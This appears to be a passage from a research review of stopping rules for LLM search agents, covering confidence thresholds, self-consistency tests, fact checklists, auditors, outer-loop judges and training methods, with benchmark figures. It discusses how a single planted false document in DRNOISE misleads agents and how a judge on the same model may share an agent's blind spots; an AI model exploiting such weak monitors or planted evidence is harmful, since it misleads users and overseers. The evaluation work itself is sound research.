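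Early stopping doesn't explain every failure. GPT-5.4 switched to the false answer on 68 tasks that it had solved before, and in ten of them it had already retrieved a complete chain of true records but didn't use them properly.

A general instruction to verify evidence raised GPT-5.4's score from 12 to 28 correct out of 100 tasks in the run used for these tests. Instructions that distinguished summaries from underlying records raised it to 67, but they also hinted at the trap. When the researchers gave the model all the true records along with the false document, it got 91 right. It could usually work out the truth from the records, but it often stopped before collecting them.

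### Neither rule fits well

The small models that knew their deadline waited until the end, both when searches were free and when each one had a price. A maximiser might also wait when searches are free, but a change in price should change when it stops. Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to the price, but it didn't take account of whether its tool had failed, which determines what another search is worth.

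An agent that edits the first plausible page, or accepts the first defensible mechanism, could be a satisficer with a low aspiration level, but two findings count against this. First, a satisficer with a fixed standard should usually work longer on harder tasks, because it takes longer to find something that meets the standard. Liu and colleagues found almost no relation between task difficulty and an agent's effort, with correlations of about 0.03, though they judged difficulty by how well the other six agents did, which is only a rough measure. Second, Simon's satisficer lowers its standards when a search goes badly. Most of the agents with a broken tool did not lower theirs until the enforced rule made them accept an answer from memory.

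The way developers train these models may explain both faults. Xie and colleagues suggest that rewarding only the final result encourages overlong reasoning, while Liu and colleagues suggest that similarly coarse rewards may lead agents to stop investigating too soon. Both explanations could be right, because a reward for the final answer gives a model little direct information about when it should have stopped searching. Training could therefore leave errors in either direction, though neither group tested this.

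Many agents may keep searching until they find something that looks like an answer. That would explain why they continue when a tool is broken or when they are asked who won the 2030 World Cup, but stop when they find a false summary. A further test in *DRNOISE* supports this. The researchers left the false document in place and replaced one chain of true records with a report that stated the right answer directly. GPT-5.4 then answered 63 tasks correctly, up from 12, although the collection had already supported the right answer.

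The guess doesn't apply to every model. Gemini-3 Flash often kept reading after it had found the paper it needed, and Qwen3-32B in its thinking mode answered when its search tool had returned nothing useful.

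## Stopping rules built into AI search agents

Many search agents hardly use their own evidence to decide when to stop, so developers have begun to build the decision into the software or the training. The rule that forces an agent to stop after five useless results in a row is one of the simplest. Other methods measure sufficiency more directly, using signals such as the agent's confidence or the share of the necessary facts it has found. Most of them set a level that counts as enough, so they are forms of satisficing. A few estimate whether more searching would still help, which is closer to maximising.

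### Confidence in a provisional answer

In *RIVO*, Li, Huang and Yu (2026) gave two existing research agents a stopping rule similar to the workshop agent's credence threshold. After each search, the software has the model write a provisional answer and records the probability the model gave to each token (a word or part of a word). If the average probability is above 0.95, the search ends.

If the average is lower, the software measures the model's attention, meaning how heavily it weighs each part of the text it has read. If attention has become more concentrated since the first search, the model has to treat its answer as a hypothesis and look for contradictions. If it hasn't, and the newest documents get less attention than the ones before, the agent has to try a new direction. Otherwise it carries on, unless a second model with only 0.6 billion parameters recommends a change of direction.

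On 359 test questions, the full system raised one agent's success rate from 53.5% to 59.3%. The confidence threshold alone raised it to 56.3%. When the small model made all the decisions by itself, including when to stop, the rate fell to 47.9%, below the agent's original 53.5%.

An average of token probabilities is a poor substitute for a credence. Suppose the answer is a four-token name, and the model assigns the first token a probability of 85% and each of the others 99.5%, because the first token almost determines the rest. The average is 95.9%, so the search ends, although the model assigns the whole name a probability of only 84%. Even that figure measures the model's confidence rather than its accuracy.

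Li and colleagues also tried thresholds of 0.90 and 0.98, but 0.95 did best. It scored 59.3% in that comparison, the same as in the main result, so they seem to have compared thresholds on the test questions, and the rule may be partly fitted to them. On BrowseComp-Plus, a separate set of 830 difficult questions, the system gained 3.9 points instead of 5.8.

### Asking the same question several times

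Developers can also measure a model's confidence by having it answer a question repeatedly and taking the most common answer, a method called self-consistency. A fixed number of repeats wastes computation on easy questions. *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) describes a stopping rule that Aggarwal and colleagues introduced in 2023. The rule uses the votes for the two most common answers and starts from the assumption that the leader's true share of those votes is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The model stops answering once the probability that this share exceeds one-half passes a threshold.

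A 95% threshold requires four votes to none (96.9%), because three to none gives only 93.8%. If one vote goes the other way, the leader needs six votes, and if two do, it needs eight. But in the workshop the same lead was always enough, because the tests had a known reliability.

*ConSol* (2025) criticises this rule because checking after every vote increases the chance of stopping on a false lead. If a model gives two answers equally often, the first four votes will still agree one time in eight, so the rule would declare a favourite at least 12.5% of the time, despite its 95% threshold. *ConSol* instead uses Wald's sequential test, which matched the accuracy of a fixed number of repeats with fewer tokens. *CITE* (2026) provides a test whose limit on errors holds no matter when the sampling stops. *Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers* (2026) reports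 similar accuracy from fewer repeats by using what the model did on similar problems.

These tests have firmer mathematical support than the other rules for language models, but only for a narrow conclusion. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) explains that repeated answers estimate the model's most likely answer, which may not be the true one. If a model gives the same wrong answer 70% of the time and the right one otherwise, the majority of five answers will be wrong 84% of the time. Repeating the question also brings in no new documents, so all the answers rest on the same evidence.

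Agreement between two answers is closer to an independent check when the model reaches them by different methods. In *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples*, the model reasons through a problem in words and also writes a program to solve it, and sampling can stop as soon as the two answers agree.

### Evidence for every part of the question

*HALT* bases its stopping rule on a list of the facts an answer would need, not on the agent's confidence. A model writes the list before the search. For a question about where a film's director was born, the list would contain who directed the film and where that person was born. A checking model compares each retrieved sentence with the list, and the search ends once every fact has a match.

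An agent with 3 billion parameters usually searched until it ran out of rounds. The rule cut its searching by 17% and 18% on two datasets and by 2% on a third, with no clear loss of accuracy. In a timed test on one dataset, the rule cut the running time by 14%, although the checking model processed more tokens than the agent saved.

The same check can make an agent search for longer. On 511 questions from one dataset, a larger agent stopped before it had found evidence for every fact. When it had to continue until it passed the check or had used all eight rounds, its accuracy on these questions rose from 16% to 32%. Always using all eight rounds gave 31%, so most of the gain came from the extra searching. The check mainly helped to identify these questions and end some searches sooner.

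All these tests used a small pool of documents that always contained the evidence. With an ideal list of facts, the 3-billion-parameter agent passed the check on 67.6% of questions when it searched that pool, but on only 6.4% when it searched all of Wikipedia. In the Wikipedia searches, the rule was cautious but saved very little.

### An auditor that has to write the answer

Some gaps in the evidence become obvious only when someone tries to write the answer, so *Harness-Search* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) bases its stopping rule on an attempt to write one. One part of the system proposes searches, another manages a collection of up to 60 saved documents, and an auditor decides whether the search may end.

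When the first part proposes to stop, the auditor tries to write the answer from the saved documents alone. It checks whether anything is missing, whether the documents support the answer and whether they fit together. If the draft fails, the auditor describes the gap and the agent must search in a new direction. The search ends when a draft passes or after 40 turns.

On BrowseComp-Plus, the system's final collection held 57.8% of the relevant documents, compared with 52.1% without the auditor. Wang and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 3.5 to 7.9 points for the difference, but it accounts only for variation between questions. Three runs of the full system with different random seeds gave 55.0%, 57.8% and 61.5%, so the uncertainty about the auditor's contribution is wider than this interval.

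The auditor's refusals to let the agent stop often didn't lead it to new key documents. In 1,277 cases, the agent had already come across every key document before the refusal. Some of those refusals may still have been right, since the agent might have found a document without saving it. In another 1,667 cases, at least one key document was still missing, and further searching found a missing one in only 347 (21%).

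The system used about 260,000 tokens in one comparison, 13% more than its closest rival and seven times as many as Search-R1. All its parts run on the same model by default. When Wang and colleagues gave the auditor and the document manager a different 32-billion-parameter model, the share of relevant documents rose to 66.6%. This suggests a stronger auditor would help, though the change also improved which documents the system saved.

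### Reopening a finished search

*Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* describes an outer loop that checks an agent's work after the agent has stopped. The agent was trying to improve the part of an ecosystem model that predicts fires. A monitoring program starts the agent, waits for it to finish and sends a summary to a judge, a second language model. The judge compares the work with a fixed set of requirements, and the monitor can then accept the result or send the agent back to work. An instruction in the agent's prompt can't restart it, because the agent gets no further turn once it has stopped.

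In one run, the loop rejected a result that looked finished and made the agent try combinations it had skipped. The agent found nothing better and kept the original model. In another run, the loop kept the agent from stopping because the proposed improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

The loop also accepted a candidate with an overall score of 0.6767 instead of one with 0.6774, even though the agent was maximising that score, because the higher-scoring candidate did much worse in boreal forests. This works like Simon's separate aspiration levels for salary and climate, since a high average can't make up for failing in one region.

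These are individual cases, and the paper gives no average gain over many runs. The judge and the agent both ran on GPT-5.5, so the judge may well have shared some of the agent's blind spots.

### Training a model to recognise the decisive fact

Training could instead teach a model to stop at the right point by itself. Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025) tried this in *CaRT* with simulated doctor-patient conversations.

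1. After each of the patient's answers, a separate model attempts a diagnosis, which gives a success rate for every point in the conversation.
2. The researchers look for an answer that raises the success rate by at least 50%. The conversation up to that answer becomes an example of when to stop.
3. They replace only the last question and answer, so that the success rate is below 30%. The altered conversation becomes an example of when to continue.
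4. GPT-4o writes a reason for each decision, and the model learns from the decisions and the reasons.

Both conversations in a pair contain the same number of questions, so the model can't tell them apart by length. A model trained on ordinary examples became more likely to stop as a conversation went on, whatever the patient had said. After training on pairs, it became much more likely to stop just after the decisive answer.

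The trained model led to more correct diagnoses than a rule that always stopped after a fixed number of questions, set to match the model's average. Its advantage was smaller on skin diseases, which the researchers used to test it on unfamiliar cases. On new pairs, the model made the right decision 84.9% of the time without the written reasons and 66.3% with them, compared with 56.7% for the untrained model. However, in a very small test, Liu, Qu and colleagues found signs that the reasons helped the model generalise.

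In the medical conversations, the model learned to stop once it had enough evidence. For a second set of tests, on mathematics problems, the researchers labelled a point "stop" if stopping there gave a higher success rate than further reasoning. A maximiser would make the same comparison. Neither set of tests involved searching the web.

### Whether recent searches have helped

Xiong, Gungordu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Information Control for Search-Augmented LLM Reasoning*, applied a similar comparison to search. They give each search a score:

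usefulness = ρ × novelty + (1 − ρ) × effectiveness.

Novelty is high when the results differ from earlier ones. Effectiveness measures how much the new text raises the model's probability for the correct answer, and ρ sets their relative weight.

If the score stays below a threshold for several searches in a row, the software sends the agent a message to stop searching. If the agent tries to answer while recent scores are high but it still gives the correct answer too low a probability, the software sends a message to search once more. The software needs the correct answer to choose these messages, so it sends them only during training, and less often as training goes on.

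On simple questions, the finished agent made fewer searches than one trained without this control (1.6 against 2.0), but on questions that required two facts it made more (2.4 against 1.8). Xiong and colleagues then tested its stopping points by adding a search or removing the last one.

| Questions | Right answers when the agent chose | After one more search | Without its last search |
|---|---|---|---|
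| Simple | 53.3% | 51.8% | 40.1% |
| Two facts | 40.2% | 38.1% | 29.4% |

This is good evidence that the agent stopped at about the right point on average, though not on every question. The extra search also made the answers slightly worse. By Good's theorem, an agent that updates its beliefs correctly cannot expect free evidence to make its answers worse, so the model was probably misusing some of what it read.

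With 7 billion parameters, the agent averaged 47.9% on seven benchmarks. Xiong and colleagues report a gain of 9.4 points over Search-R1, but the gain was only 4.7 points over the better of the two Search-R1 versions they tested.

An agent in ordinary use has no correct answer to check against, so it needs another way to measure whether its searches are useful. The rule in *When Deep Research Agents Stagnate* (2026) relies mainly on whether searches still bring in new documents. When they don't, the rule either ends the search or, if parts of the question remain open, redirects the agent. In Li and colleagues' tests, it raised success rates by about half a point to three points.

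None of these scores subtracts a penalty for each search. The formal goal in *CaRT* comes closer, because it multiplies the reward for a right answer by a factor γ for every extra step. If γ were 0.95, an agent with a 60% chance of being right should ask another question only if that would raise its chance above about 63%. However, the medical training examples used fixed success rates.

There is little evidence that explicit prices work well. The price Zhang and colleagues stated in their prompt raised Claude Haiku 4.5's success about as much as the enforced rule did, but it didn't make the agent base its decision to stop on the evidence.

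*HALT* also tests a method based on Stop-RAG, which trains a model to estimate the value of continuing to search. The method saved almost no searches when trained on three datasets together. When trained on one alone, it cut searching on that dataset by 21% but lost 1.2 points of accuracy. No single threshold worked well on all three datasets, and one that helped on the first did harm on another. *HALT* tested its own version of the method, so the original Stop-RAG may do better.

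### When the evidence only looks sufficient

A single false document severely tests any of these rules. In *DRNOISE*, a trade review named the wrong supplier, while the certificate and shipping records pointed to the right one. The table shows what each rule would probably do with such a review, inferred from how the rules work rather than from test results.

| Rule | What it sets or estimates | Probable effect of the false review |
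|---|---|---|
| Confidence in one answer (*RIVO*) | A sufficient level | Confidence passes 0.95, so the search ends without the step that looks for contradictions |
| Agreement between repeated answers (*ConSol*) | A sufficient level | Most of the answers repeat the review |
| A match for every fact (*HALT*) | A sufficient level | The search continues unless the review also covers the certificate and the shipments |
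| A draft that passes (*Harness-Search*) | A sufficient level | The draft passes unless the auditor insists on the underlying records |
| An outer loop (*Search Discipline*) | Fixed requirements | The result depends on whether the requirements mention original records |
| Training on pairs (*CaRT*) | A level in medicine, a comparison in mathematics | The model may mistake the review for the decisive fact |
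| Usefulness of recent searches (Xiong and colleagues) | The benefit of searching | In training, the review earns no credit for effectiveness, but the finished agent has no such check |

The list of facts looks safest here because it requires evidence for each condition separately. A longer review could still meet that requirement if it covered every condition.

An auditor that runs on the agent's own model would probably accept the review as readily as the agent did. A different model might judge it more strictly, but it would still see only the documents the agent had saved. Checking that the documents support the answer also isn't enough. In the documentation tests by Liu, Silva and colleagues, only 6.1% of attempts contained invented material, but 45.5% left a reader unable to finish the task.

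Refusing to let an agent stop early can help even when nobody suspects that a document is false. In the simple model from *DRNOISE*, the agent that needed three more searches accepted the false claim 66% of the time. That would fall to 30% if the harness refused to let the agent stop until it had done the first two. This assumes that the forced searches find the right records, which seldom happened after the auditor's refusals in *Harness-Search*.
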